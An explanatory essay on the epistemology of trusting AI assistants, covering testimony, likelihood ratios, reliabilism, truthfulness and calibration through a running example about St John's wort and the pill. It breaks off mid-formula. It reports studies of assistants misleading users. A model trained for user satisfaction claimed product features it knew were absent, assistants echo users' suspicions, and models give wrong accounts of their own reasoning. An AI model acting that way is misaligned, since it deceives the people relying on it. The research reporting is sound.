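# How AI assistants affect what people believe: truthfulness, provenance, and the difference between persuading and informing

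## Learning from what others say, and from assistants

An AI assistant is a computer system that answers questions and carries out requests in ordinary language. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude are well-known examples. Each runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from an enormous amount of text how to continue a piece of writing, and many can also search the web. People use assistants to draft emails and write software, but also to find things out, and they come to believe much of what they read in the answers.

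An answer can make a person more confident in a claim without giving her good grounds for it. *Knowledge support* is the degree to which an answer gives her good grounds for a true belief. A lucky guess may look the same as a well-researched reply and be just as convincing, but it has almost no knowledge support.

Suppose Ana is on the contraceptive pill and is thinking of trying St John's wort, a herbal remedy for low mood. She asks an assistant whether the herb weakens the pill. The assistant says it does, because St John's wort makes the liver break down the pill's hormones faster, so less of them stays in the blood. It also links to a medical page. The answer is true, but Ana has no training in pharmacology, and a false answer could also have come with a reason and a link.

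### Who asks, and about what

Questions like Ana's are now common. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults in February. It found that 49% use chatbots, up from 33% in the summer of 2024, when Pew worded the question slightly differently. It also found that 42% use them to search for information, 20% for medical advice and 13% for news. Sixty percent read the AI summaries that search engines place above their results, so at least one adult in ten reads AI-written answers without using a chatbot.

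Pew asked about health again in June, and Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (2026) reports that 34% of adults use chatbots for at least one of eight health-related reasons. A quarter want to work out what is causing their symptoms, 22% want information about treatments, and 18% ask about things they are uncomfortable discussing. The rise from 20% to 34% in four months is probably due more to the wording than to growth in use, since the June survey offered a list of reasons that included lab results and saving money. Of these users, 95% call the information at least somewhat helpful, though that measures satisfaction and not accuracy. In a February poll by the health policy organisation KFF, reported in The Star's *Why many Americans are turning to AI for health advice* (2026), about eight in ten US adults had sought health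 information from a professional in the past year, compared with about three in ten from AI tools.

News is a smaller use of chatbots. According to the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), weekly use for news rose from 7% to 10% globally in a year, and only 1% of people call AI their main news source. Press Gazette (2026) found no rise in the UK or the US in the same data.

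Estimates of how many people use chatbots for political information depend a good deal on the question asked. AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), a summer poll of 1,036 US adults, found that 11% get information about the government from a chatbot at least once a day, up from 6% in 2024, while 78% do so less than weekly or never. In Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), a March poll of 1,000 adults, 56% said they never use chatbots to inform themselves about politics. But 24% said they use them to fact-check something they had seen or heard, so some people use assistants to check other people's claims as well as to get new information.

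Stated trust in chatbots is low. Only 7% of AP-NORC's respondents trust a chatbot's information about the government a great deal or quite a bit, the lowest figure among fifteen sources. But averages like this combine users and non-users, whose levels of trust differ considerably. The Reuters Institute found that 44% of chatbot users trust news from chatbots, compared with 17% of non-users.

### Belief, justification and testimony

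To believe something is to take it to be true. Ana believes that the herb weakens the pill if she would say so when asked and would act on it, for instance by leaving the jar on the shelf. A belief is *justified* when the person who holds it has good reasons for it. If Ana had settled the question by tossing a coin, she might have reached the same true belief without any justification. On the standard analysis, knowledge is justified true belief, although some justified true beliefs still seem to fall short of knowledge.

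Some reasons for belief come from seeing, remembering or working things out, but many come from *testimony*, which is learning something from what someone says. Nobody remembers being born, so everyone learns their date of birth from a parent or a certificate.

Hardwig's *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) starts from a list of his own beliefs, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car stalls because of its carburettor. He didn't have the evidence for any of them. He could imagine collecting it for any single belief, but not for all of them, because life is too short and much of the evidence takes years of training to understand. Instead, he had good reasons to believe that experts had good reasons to believe these claims. A layperson's reasons of this kind are about the expert, and in particular about whether the expert has done the necessary inquiry. The layperson may be unable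 to repeat that inquiry, judge its quality, or even understand it.

Hardwig argues that B's belief is still rational. If it weren't, the more a culture knew, the less rational its members would be, since each of them would hold more beliefs at second hand. He also argues against the advice to think for oneself, because a person who followed it on every subject would end up with "relatively uninformed, unreliable, crude, untested, and therefore irrational beliefs". Checking up on an expert still leaves her dependent on experts, because the way to check on a cardiologist is to ask other doctors. Experts also depend on one another within their own fields. Hardwig's example is a particle physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not know how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in it.

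One step in Hardwig's argument is open to dispute. He holds that B's reasons are not evidence for the claim, because the case for the claim is no stronger after B hears about A's evidence than it was before. This seems odd from B's position. If pharmacologists say yes more often when an interaction is real than when it isn't, then a pharmacologist's yes is evidence for Ana in the ordinary sense. Hardwig anticipated this objection and fell back on the weaker point that B's reasons depend on A's, which is enough for his argument. A chain of people who each trust the next must end with somebody who has the evidence, or none of them has a sound basis for the belief.

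*Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea of dependence to AI systems, which increasingly stand between people and the experts they rely on and may themselves draw on other AI systems. Some philosophers deny that AI systems hold justified beliefs, but Marchal and colleagues argue that a system can yield justified outputs without understanding, so long as it reliably tracks the truth. Ana doesn't need to settle that dispute, but she does need the sentence on her screen to connect, by some dependable route, to the people who studied the herb.

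### How people decide whom to believe

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether a hearer needs independent reasons to trust a speaker. John Locke thought that adopting other people's opinions does not add to our knowledge, even when those opinions are true. Thomas Reid thought that people are naturally disposed to speak the truth and to believe what they hear, and that they are entitled to rely on both dispositions.

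In *Epistemic Vigilance*, Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) propose that people have a set of mental mechanisms for guarding against misinformation, which work alongside trust. They compare this to walking through a crowd, where pedestrians can trust one another not to collide because each pays some attention to the others. Some experiments seemed to contradict this. Daniel Gilbert and colleagues showed people sentences such as "A Monishna is a star", supposedly about words in the Hopi language, and then signalled whether each sentence was true or false. People whom the experimenters distracted during the signal tended to remember false sentences as true, as though they believed each sentence at first and needed further effort to reject it. Sperber and colleagues reply that nobody had any reason to care about Monishnas. When Uri Hasson and colleagues used sentences whose falsehood would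 matter, such as "Patrick is a good father", the automatic acceptance disappeared. Sperber and colleagues call several of their own assumptions speculative, but it seems well supported that checking takes effort and that people make that effort when the answer matters to them.

People check both the speaker and the message. When judging the speaker, they look first at competence, and the best guide to that is track record. Even three-year-olds prefer informants who have been right before. Adults can trust a friend on one subject but not another. They also take shortcuts. In one study, people judged the trustworthiness of a face in a tenth of a second, and their judgments correlated strongly (0.73) with those that others made without a time limit.

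A competent speaker may still have a motive to mislead. A friend who knows about Japanese prints deserves less trust when she is selling one. Hardwig also accepts that a layperson may reasonably refuse to defer to an expert who has an interest in the outcome or is covering for colleagues. He adds that such suspicions matter more to laypeople than to the expert's peers, because peers can test the argument.

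Speakers also have a personal reason to be right. When they assert something, they vouch for it, and someone who misinforms the people she deals with every week will damage her reputation. Licences and professional qualifications serve a similar purpose among strangers.

Agreement between speakers is harder to use as evidence. Sperber and colleagues point out that a widely shared opinion gives a good reason for belief only if people came to it independently. If ten neighbours all heard a rumour from the same cousin, their agreement is no better evidence than the cousin's word alone. People tend to notice this lack of independence when they see the claim being passed on, but miss it when the claim has spread through a whole population.

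People test whether a message fits with what they already believe. Someone who thinks Gil is a doctor and then hears that he is 22 has to reject the new claim or revise an existing belief, because medical training takes too long for a 22-year-old to have finished it. This check takes little effort, since understanding a sentence already brings the relevant background beliefs to mind, but its reliability depends on how accurate those beliefs are.

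### How an assistant produces an answer

The first stage is training on text, which Heersmink, de Rooij and colleagues describe in *A phenomenology and epistemology of large language models*. A program receives a sequence of words from a huge collection of books, articles, websites and forums, and predicts the next *token* (a word or piece of a word). It then compares its prediction with the actual text and adjusts its internal numbers, or weights, to reduce the error. After a vast number of repetitions, it predicts well. Nobody has to mark the sentences true or false. But to predict writing about drug interactions well, the program has to pick up a good deal about drug interactions, and so its weights come to hold a lot of information about the world.

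A model at this stage continues text and doesn't reliably answer questions. Developers therefore train it further, first on examples of good answers and then on ratings. In the classic version, people pick the better of two answers, a second program learns to predict their choices, and developers adjust the model to give answers that the second program scores highly. Developers can often score answers in mathematics and code by testing whether they are correct, but for many everyday questions they rely on judgement. A rater who can't check a claim about liver enzymes will reward an answer that looks right.

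Then Ana types her question. The model produces its reply token by token, each one depending on the question and the reply so far. If the assistant uses web search, it first retrieves pages and adds their text to the model's input alongside Ana's question. The reply can then draw on a page published last week as well as on the model's weights, and a link at the bottom doesn't show which parts came from the page and which from the weights.

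### Which checks still work

Track record probably loses the most value as a guide when the source is an assistant. Ana's pharmacist answers questions about medicines year after year, but the assistant answers questions about recipes, tax and medicines, and its success with one subject is a poor guide to its success with another. She finds out whether a recipe was right when she cooks it, but she may never find out whether advice about a pill was. Developers also replace their models often, so her experience may be of a system that no longer exists. Published accuracy tests can make up for some of this if she knows about them.

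An assistant's motives are harder to read than a person's, but not always worse. A shopkeeper who sells St John's wort has a reason to tell Ana not to worry, while the assistant has no stock to sell. But the company behind it wants her to come back, and training on ratings favours answers that people like. Ana can't see either influence in the reply. She also has no face or voice to go by, but this matters less than one might think, because the research that Sperber and colleagues review shows that even trained observers are bad at spotting lies from a speaker's behaviour.

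An assistant's reply more clearly lacks the personal stake that a human adviser can have in being right. A pharmacist who gives dangerous advice may lose her licence. The assistant's reply reads like an assertion, but no particular person has vouched for it. The company's reputation depends on its answers as a whole, which puts some pressure on average quality but very little on any single reply.

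In conversation, assistants give cues that normally come from a person. Heersmink and colleagues observe that assistants use the word "I", take follow-up questions and seem to understand them, so users come to treat the program as a "quasi-other", something between an object and a person. They argue that this encourages trust whether or not the system deserves it. In an experiment described in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026), people did find false health answers more credible when they came from a chattier chatbot.

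Ana might ask a second assistant the same question. If it agreed with the first, she would have more reason to believe the answer, but less than if two pharmacists had each looked into the matter and agreed. Developers train their models on heavily overlapping text, so a mistake that is common online can turn up in both assistants' answers.

Ana can judge what is plausible as well as ever, but only within the limits of what she knows. In March 2023 Heersmink asked ChatGPT when Leonardo painted the Mona Lisa, and it answered 1802. Anyone who knows that Leonardo died in 1519 will catch the error, but other readers have no reason to doubt the date. Ana knows as little about liver enzymes as those readers do about Leonardo, so the reason in the answer she got helps only to the extent that she can compare it with something she learned elsewhere.

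Ana can still go to someone else after asking the assistant. She can ring the pharmacist or open the link. Across 27 markets, the Reuters Institute found that 9% of people use chatbots for news and 4% say they always or often click through from a chatbot to the original news source, which is a little under half of the users, by their own account. People who click through from chatbots are also more likely than those who click through from search or social media to say they do it to verify the news or to learn more about the source. If Ana follows her link and finds a drug regulator's notice describing the interaction, she is then taking the regulator's word for it rather than the assistant's.

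## When an assistant's answer gives knowledge

Suppose Ana neither opens the link nor rings the pharmacist. She reads the answer, believes it and leaves the St John's wort on the shelf. Her belief that the herb weakens the pill is true, but whether it counts as knowledge depends on how the assistant produced the answer and, on some accounts, on what reasons she could give for her belief.

### How much an answer should change a belief

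Before she asks, Ana is 50% confident that the herb weakens the pill. Suppose the assistant has already answered the same question about 100 herbs that weaken the pill and 100 that don't, and said yes for 80 of the first group and 20 of the second. Of those 100 yeses, 80 were right, so a yes should raise Ana's confidence to 80%. The *likelihood ratio* is how many times as probable an answer is if the claim is true than if it is false. Here it is 80% divided by 20%, or 4. For other starting points, she can multiply her odds by this ratio. If she had started at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, the same yes would have brought her to even odds, or 50%.

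A very cautious assistant might answer yes for 95 of the harmful herbs and 95 of the harmless ones. Its likelihood ratio is then 1, so its yes is no evidence and Ana should stay at 50%. But the reply could still include a paragraph about liver enzymes and a link, and she might well come away 90% sure, a 40-point change based on an answer with no knowledge support. A reader who distrusts chatbots may instead barely change her belief from 50%, even when an answer has a ratio of 19 and justifies 95%.

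Ana can't see the ratio on her screen, because it depends on what the assistant would have answered if the herb had been harmless.

A user's own knowledge can make up for a poor source. *Taking It Not at Face Value* (Iizuka 2024) gives a simple model in which an assistant is right 60% of the time and its user can tell true answers from false ones 90% of the time. Of 100 answers, 60 are true, and she accepts 54 of them. She also accepts 4 of the 40 false ones. So 54 of the 58 answers she believes are true, or 93%. The improvement over 60% comes from her own judgment. If she judged no better than chance, she would accept 30 true answers and 20 false ones, and 60% of what she believed would be true, the same as the assistant's rate. Ana knows nothing about liver enzymes, so her judgment of answers about them is probably close to chance. Iizuka also cautions that nobody knows whether an AI system's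 falsehoods show the signs that help people catch a human speaker's.

### Testimony, instrument or a third kind of source

Philosophers disagree about what kind of source an assistant is. This matters because they have worked out different conditions for learning from a speaker and from an instrument.

Christopher Green holds that beliefs from talking machines can rest on testimony. His premises all concern the hearer, who takes in the same content as she would from a person, uses the same abilities, has the same experience and ends up with a belief of the same standing. He concludes that a separate category would add nothing. The main objection is that theories of testimony commonly require a speaker who intends to tell the hearer something, who is responsible for its truth and whom the hearer can trust as a person, as Freiman (2023) points out in *Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational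 AI*. Elizabeth Fricker accordingly classes automated train announcements as fake testimony.

Some theories also require the speaker to believe what she says, which seems too strong. Pritchard (2026), in *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, retells Jennifer Lackey's example of a creationist schoolteacher who teaches evolution well but doesn't believe it. Pritchard thinks her pupils would feel betrayed if they found out, but he agrees that they can and should rely on what she teaches. Still, the teacher means to inform her pupils and is accountable to a school, so the example doesn't show that the other requirements are too strong.

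A rival view is that Ana reads the assistant as she would read a thermometer, because it is a machine and people learn from machines by perceiving an output and drawing an inference. On Ernest Sosa's version, the instrument must be reliable and the user must have some basis for assuming so, such as a long run of good readings or another person's word. Heersmink and colleagues also class beliefs from chatbots as instrumental, though unusual because the user can ask follow-up questions and challenge the reply. Freiman objects that these theories suit devices like fuel gauges, where the petrol in the tank moves the needle and the philosopher asks whether the gauge and the driver's eyes are working. The theories leave out the content of an assistant's output, which is a sentence and could be about anything.

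Freiman therefore proposes a third category, *technology-based beliefs*, for beliefs whose source is not human but whose content comes in ordinary language. Ana's case fits this category well. But as Iizuka points out, Freiman hasn't said when such a belief is justified, which is the question the category was needed to answer.

On Iizuka's own proposal, a user who takes the output at face value is treating the assistant as a testifier, and a user who interprets the output is treating the assistant as an instrument. Iizuka keeps a clock ten minutes fast and, when it reads 1:55, knows that the time is about 1:45. This works because the clock's error is constant. Iizuka also found that ChatGPT often translated the philosophical term "defeat" with a Japanese word for losing a fight, and a user who knows this can put in the right word. Similarly, someone who knew that an assistant warned about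 nearly every herb could ignore its warnings. Ana doesn't know which errors her assistant tends to make, and they may change with the next model. She takes the answer at face value, so on Iizuka's scheme, whether she gains knowledge depends on how reliable the assistant is and how well she can filter its answers.

AI assistants may not fit a single category. In an abstract for UC Irvine's *Epistemology of AI Conference* (2026), John Greco lists four models, in which the system is an external instrument, an artificial agent, part of an extended agent or part of a group agent. He suggests that different models may suit different technologies. But one assistant can work in several ways within a single reply, taking one sentence from a regulator's page and producing the next from the model's weights. Edward Mark's abstract for the same conference gives a narrower account, in which a model's output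 reports what some expert would say. Ana's belief is then justified if such an expert statement exists, the model reports it reliably, and she has good reason to think that it does. *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* (2026), a Virginia Tech thesis, proposes reasoning about AI systems as if they were human testifiers, in the way scientists use models, without claiming that the systems have a speaker's intentions.

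This dispute matters less in Ana's case than it might seem. Most accounts that state conditions for knowledge require the source to be dependable on the topic in question, and many also require the user to have some reason to think it is. They differ more about what "dependable" means.

### Three true answers

Three versions of Ana's case, with the same words on her screen in each, show the differences. In the *leaflet* case, the assistant has found the official leaflet for her pill and restated its warning. In the *guess* case, it has no information about this herb and said yes because that sounded like the more likely reply. In the *echo* case, Ana wrote that she suspected the herb of weakening her pill, and the assistant agreed, as it would have agreed with the opposite suspicion.

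Ana ends up with a true belief every time, but the likelihood ratio is high only in the leaflet case. In the guess and echo cases it is 1, and she is right through *epistemic luck*, meaning the way she formed her belief could just as easily have given her a false one.

Reliabilism, an account of justification developed by Alvin Goldman, holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that generally produces true beliefs, whether or not the believer knows this about the process. *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (Hila, 2024) applies this account to assistants. By this standard, the belief in the leaflet case is justified. The belief in the echo case isn't, unless Ana has unusually good hunches about herbs, since all she gets back is her hunch. The guess is harder to classify. The resulting belief is justified if the process is "asking this assistant a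 question", which may give true answers nearly all the time, but not if the process is "asking this assistant about a herb it has no information on". Both descriptions are accurate, and reliabilism by itself doesn't tell us which to use.

Other philosophers require *safety*, meaning that a belief formed in the same way could not easily have been false. Because the chemistry is fixed, Ana's belief that the herb weakens the pill could hardly have been false, so the test has to cover the other answers she could easily have received and believed. The guess fails because the assistant might as easily have answered no. The echo fails because Ana would have typed the opposite suspicion in a slightly different mood. The leaflet case passes if the assistant would normally have found the leaflet. If it could as easily have used a herb seller's page that denied the interaction, Ana was lucky there too,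 even though the leaflet is sound.

A third account is internalism, on which Ana knows only if she can back up her belief with reasons. She can give the same reasons in all three cases: the point about liver enzymes and a link she hasn't opened. An internalist must therefore judge all three cases alike, which seems wrong, since only one involves a source with any information. But internalism is the only one of the three standards Ana can apply without knowing what happened inside the assistant. It also explains why opening the link helps. In the leaflet case she would find the official warning and gain a new reason, and in the other two she might find a page that doesn't support the answer.

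### Whether a reliable assistant can still be unsafe

Pritchard argues that current assistants are reliable but unsafe. He illustrates the difference with a parachute that opens 99% of the time but, because of a design flaw, nearly fails on every jump. It is statistically reliable, but nobody should trust it. Similarly, someone who thinks about the odds can be almost certain that her lottery ticket has lost, but she doesn't know it, because she would have been wrong if a few balls had fallen differently. She does know it once she reads the result in a respected newspaper, because newspapers are careful to print the right numbers.

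Pritchard then argues that an assistant is more like the parachute than the newspaper. Assistants sometimes invent facts and even sources. An image model may describe one picture correctly and fail completely on another that looks identical to people. When a user objects to a false answer, the assistant usually withdraws it at once, which Pritchard takes as a sign that it was never aiming at the truth. He concludes that because errors can easily turn up in unexpected places, simply trusting an assistant cannot give knowledge, however often it is right. Someone who also checks the answer can still gain knowledge with its help. In his abstract for the UC Irvine conference, Nikolaj Pedersen reaches a similar conclusion about many true beliefs based on AI, drawing largely on research on altered images.

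The fact that assistants make surprising errors doesn't by itself show that this answer could easily have been wrong. An assistant that invents court cases may be dependable on a well-documented drug interaction. The system's indifference to the truth doesn't matter much either, because a thermometer is also indifferent to it. Piller (2019), in *Beware of Safety*, has a more basic objection to this argument. He argues that people want to be safe from error themselves, so that they get the right answers whatever those are, and that it serves no further interest for a particular belief to be safely true. If he is right, Ana should worry less about whether this one answer might have been wrong and more about whether her way of finding out about medicines protects her from mistakes.

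Researchers can measure how close errors lie to right answers. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on tasks that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. They wrote 136 families of four closely related questions, changing names, layout or the order of clauses, and put each question to each model six times. From these runs they calculated the usual single-try accuracy and a stricter score, the probability that a model answers all four versions correctly on four tries each, which takes sixteen right answers. The best five models scored 96% to 98% on single tries but averaged 86% on the stricter score, with a range from 80.5% to 92.4%.

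Some drop was inevitable, because a single wrong answer among sixteen fails the whole family, but the drop is smaller than random errors would produce. A model that is right 97.8% of the time, with its errors scattered at random, would get all sixteen answers right about 70% of the time. GPT-6.2 Astra, which has that accuracy, did so 92.4% of the time, so its errors must be concentrated in a few questions. On a typical question, it had a 97.9% chance of being right at least once in four tries and a 97.5% chance of being right all four times. These figures are close because it nearly always got a question right every time or wrong every time, so asking again would rarely have exposed a mistake. Other models were less consistent, and on average about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got right on some tries and wrong on others.

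Rewording a question revealed more. For the twelve best models, most families with any failure had exactly one version that the model got wrong, and it answered the other three correctly on every try. A user who asked one of those three would get a true answer without learning that a small change in wording would have produced a false one, which is close to what philosophers mean by an unsafe belief. But for most families, the best models' answers stayed correct under every change that Kelly and colleagues tried. On this evidence, safety varies by question, and Pritchard's verdict on assistants as a whole is too broad.

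The 86% is not an estimate for questions like Ana's, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong during the writing, 58% of the families included an image, and the models couldn't search the web. People made mistakes too. Without tools, they answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly on one try, and Kelly and colleagues didn't test them on the variants. If the standard of safety were so strict that one mistake on a neighbouring question ruled out knowledge, people would probably know much less than they ordinarily think they do.

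### Which kind of question Ana has asked

Suppose an assistant gets 950 out of 1,000 questions right, and its developer advertises 95% accuracy. Nine hundred of the questions are everyday ones, and it gets 890 of them right, or 98.9%. The other hundred are on obscure topics, with little written about them for a model to learn from, and it gets 60 right. The obscure questions are a tenth of the total but account for 40 of the 50 errors.

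If Ana's question were a random draw from the thousand, 95% would be the right level of confidence. But she has asked a particular question, and she should be almost 99% sure if it is an everyday one and only 60% sure if it is obscure. For yes-or-no questions where both answers are equally likely beforehand, and the assistant is equally accurate whether the correct answer is yes or no, the likelihood ratio is 89 for everyday questions and 1.5 for obscure ones. Ana can't tell from the reply which kind she has asked. St John's wort is a popular remedy, so her question is probably an everyday one. It may become obscure if she adds a rare liver condition or an unusual brand of pill, but she can't tell at what point it would. If she thought the two kinds equally likely, her confidence should be about 79%.

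Philosophers call this the *reference-class problem*. Every question belongs to many classes, and an assistant may have a different success rate in each. Ana's question is about medicines, herbs, contraception and one particular brand. A narrower class is more relevant to her, but testers will have tried fewer questions from it. The narrowest class contains only her own question, on which the assistant is either right or wrong. The same difficulty arose for reliabilism with the guess. In practice, the best she can do is find the narrowest class with a decent published test.

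A real system's scores can differ widely between classes of task. On Kelly and colleagues' strict score, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon reached 80.5% overall, 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, and 69.9% on visual tasks. Someone who knew only the overall figure would trust it too little on mathematical tasks and too much on visual ones.

An assistant could help by indicating when a question lies outside its competence. In *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI*, Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026) argue that good average performance isn't enough to justify relying on a particular output, because users may not know when a competent system has begun to fail. They want systems to indicate their limits while the user is deciding whether to rely on them, suggest what she should do about those limits, and let her inspect and contest the evidence. They don't offer a way to measure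 whether a system follows these principles, but the likelihood ratio suggests one. Ana learns something from a warning only if it appears more often on wrong answers than on right ones. A disclaimer on every reply appears equally often on both, so its ratio is 1.

Most of the failures Kelly and colleagues studied carried no warning. They had a model label the failures, and it found expressions of doubt or alternative answers in 39% of those by Anthropic's models, 14% of those by Google's and 7% of those by OpenAI's. They didn't label the correct answers, so they can't tell whether models hedge more often when wrong.

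### Whether Ana needs reasons of her own

Hila accepts that assistants increasingly meet the reliabilist standard but argues that they fail the internalist one because they lack *reflective knowledge*, which requires access to the reasons why a claim is well founded. Hila's example is the proof that transfinite numbers exist. One person accepts the result because mathematicians do, and another follows the proof and can see why it holds. According to Hila, a language model is never in the second person's position, because it has no access to the reasons behind its outputs and can't evaluate evidence for itself. It passes on what people have already justified. A user who settles for its correct answers then has less justification than if she had worked through the reasons.

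One reply, from Hardwig's argument about experts, is that this standard would rule out most of what people learn from each other. Hila largely concedes this and asks only that people apply strict standards in their own field and keep evaluating their sources in others. By this weaker standard, Ana doesn't have to understand liver enzymes, though it would be better if she did. She needs some reason to think the assistant is reliable about medicines, such as published tests of its answers on drug interactions.

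The assistant's own lack of reasons also matters less than Hila suggests. A textbook can't evaluate evidence either, yet Hila agrees that students get most of their abstract knowledge from textbooks, classrooms and other institutions. Students can learn from textbooks because people with reasons wrote and checked them. Ana is connected to such people in much the same way in the leaflet case, but not in the guess case. The problem there is the missing connection, which would be just as serious if a pharmacist had guessed.

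Ana might also ask the assistant for its reasons, but *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (Chacón Sartori, 2026) gives her grounds for caution. In one experiment, language models adjusted a compiler, the program that turns code into machine instructions, and explained their choices. They often improved the result while misidentifying the cause, and their success rate was 31 percentage points higher than their rate of correct explanation. In a second experiment, they tuned the settings of a machine-learning program, and their rate of accurate diagnosis was 30 points higher than their success rate. The explanations were equally coherent in both experiments. These results show that a model's coherent explanation can be wrong even when its action succeeds, though two technical tasks can't show how common this is elsewhere.

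But Ana only needs a true reason that she can assess, whether or not it is what led the assistant to its answer. This can work very well in mathematics, where anyone with the training can check a proof line by line, and sometimes a computer can too. Kelly and colleagues cite AI-assisted, formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Results like this also count against Hila's claim that models only pass on what people have already justified. Ana can't check an explanation about liver enzymes line by line, but it gives her something specific to look for in the leaflet or ask the pharmacist about.

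## Truthfulness, honesty and calibration

Published test results could give Ana a reason to trust an assistant about medicines if she knows what the testers measured. Developers describe their models as accurate, truthful, honest or well calibrated, but a model can have any one of these qualities without the other three.

### Four qualities that can come apart

*Accuracy* is the share of questions a system answers correctly. *Truthfulness* is its tendency to avoid asserting falsehoods, so replying "I don't know" lowers its accuracy but not its truthfulness. *Honesty* is a match between what it asserts and what it represents as true. *Calibration* is a match between its confidence and its accuracy, so that claims it makes with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time.

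Four hypothetical assistants each answer the question about the pill for 100 herbs, 50 of which weaken it. The *leaflet reader* has learned the false idea that no herb affects any medicine, but its developer makes it recite the official warnings for five herbs and decline every other question. It gives each warning with 60% confidence. The *shop's assistant* learned about herbs from a seller's catalogue. It represents all of them as harmless and says so with 99% confidence. The *guesser* has good information about 60 herbs and guesses about the other 40, getting half of those right. It states 99% confidence every time. The *coin-flipper* has the right answer for every herb but picks its reply at random and states 50% confidence.

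| Assistant | Right | Wrong | No answer | Stated confidence | The one quality it has |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaflet reader | 5 | 0 | 95 | 60% | Truthfulness |
| Shop's assistant | 50 | 50 | 0 | 99% | Honesty |
| Guesser | 80 | 20 | 0 | 99% | Accuracy |
| Coin-flipper | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50% | Calibration |

A ranking by accuracy would put the guesser first, even though 20 of its answers are false and nothing in them would warn Ana.

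Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) drew the distinction between truthfulness and honesty in *Truthful AI*. They also call a system *undeluded* if it believes only what is true. A system that is honest and undeluded is truthful, because it asserts only what it believes and believes only truths. An honest system with false beliefs, like the shop's assistant, will state falsehoods.

Evans and colleagues would hold AI systems to a standard of truthfulness rather than honesty. Outsiders can judge truthfulness by checking a statement against the facts, but judging honesty requires a way to read the system's beliefs, and a developer could escape that check by building a system that nobody can interpret. Enforcing honesty could also backfire. If training rewards a false statement and penalises dishonesty, a system can satisfy both by coming to believe the falsehood. Since no system can avoid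 every mistake, Evans and colleagues would penalise only *negligent falsehoods*, statements that were unacceptably likely to be false and that an AI system of the time could have recognised as such.

A system can meet this standard perfectly by never answering, or while misleading people with true statements. Somebody also has to decide what counts as false, and Evans and colleagues worry that governments could use that power for censorship or propaganda. Honesty still matters, partly because it affects how developers can fix errors. Giving the shop's assistant the official leaflets should improve its answers, but more information wouldn't help the coin-flipper, which already has the right answers.

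### Whether assistants are indifferent to truth

Honesty makes sense only for a system that represents some things as true. Some critics deny that language models do, and a few describe what assistants produce as *bullshit*. In *On Bullshit* (1986), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt defined the word as speech produced with indifference to whether it is true. A liar, unlike a bullshitter, has to keep track of the truth in order to avoid it. Hicks, Humphries and Slater applied the idea to AI in *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024). *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) summarises their distinction between soft bullshit, which is indifferent to truth, and hard bullshit, which also misleads the audience about the speaker's motives.

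The argument for the soft version is that speech is bullshit if whatever produces it is indifferent to truth, and that a language model is indifferent to truth because it generates words according to how likely they are to follow the previous ones. If both claims are true, even an assistant's true answers are bullshit.

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) state the second premise strongly in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*. They describe a model as taking a random walk through a network of words, where the same process produces true and false continuations. In their view, hallucination is how such a system normally works, and its answers are right only when patterns in text happen to match the facts or when something outside the model constrains it. They argue that adding web search makes the system "more convincing rather than more knowing".

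But not caring about the truth is different from giving answers that don't depend on it. Training can make a model track the truth without caring about it, much as a thermometer tracks the temperature. When developers reward correct answers in mathematics, they strengthen whatever inside the model produces those answers. The model's answers come to depend on the truth instead of matching it by chance, although nothing in the model intends this. A defender of the charge may be right that Frankfurt was talking about a speaker's attitude and that a model has no concern for truth, but then the word no longer helps Ana decide whether to believe what she reads.

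Researchers can measure how closely a model's claims match the facts. Liang and colleagues did so in a simulated shop, where an assistant helped customers who wanted a particular feature but could see only the prices. In some scenarios the assistant had information that the cheapest product had the feature, in others that the product lacked it, and in the rest it had no information either way. A small open model, Llama-3-8B, claimed the feature for 87.5% of the products that had it and 11.8% of those that lacked it, a likelihood ratio of about 7. After further training to maximise users' immediate satisfaction, the model claimed the feature for 97.8% of the products that had it and 67.9% of those that lacked it, a ratio of 1.4. When it had no information either way, it claimed the feature 84.5% of the time, up from 20.9%. Evaluators gave the top rating to more than 80% of the retrained model's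 responses, a much higher share than before.

The model had mostly kept its information but stopped reporting it. Liang and colleagues tested this by asking the model the same questions in multiple-choice form and treating the probability it gave each option as its belief. Their Bullshit Index is 1 minus the strength of the correlation between these beliefs and the model's claims. An honest system scores near 0 even when its beliefs are false, and so does a consistent liar, whose claims are the reverse of its beliefs. A system whose claims are unrelated to its beliefs scores 1. The extra training raised the index by 0.285.

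A multiple-choice answer is an output, so it may be a poor guide to what the model represents as true. Llama-3-8B is small and dates from 2024, and developers of large assistants reward more than immediate satisfaction, so the percentages don't carry over to ChatGPT or Claude. But the experiment does count against the idea that every language model is inherently indifferent to truth, because the same model tracked the facts fairly well or hardly at all depending on its training.

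### Why models state falsehoods confidently

Many false answers occur because the model lacks the information and answers anyway, which is a simpler cause than a tendency to please the user. For *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn.

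Their explanation begins with the first stage of training, in which a model learns to continue text. Spelling follows patterns, so a model that has seen enough words can spell new ones. But a person's birthday doesn't follow from anything else about them, so a model can't work it out if the date was missing from the training text.

To prove that this leads to errors, Kalai and colleagues compare writing true statements with the easier task of sorting statements into true and false. Any model can do the sorting if testers count a statement as "true" when the model gives it more than a certain probability. The test set is half true statements and half random false ones. They prove that

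error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting − V/E − δ

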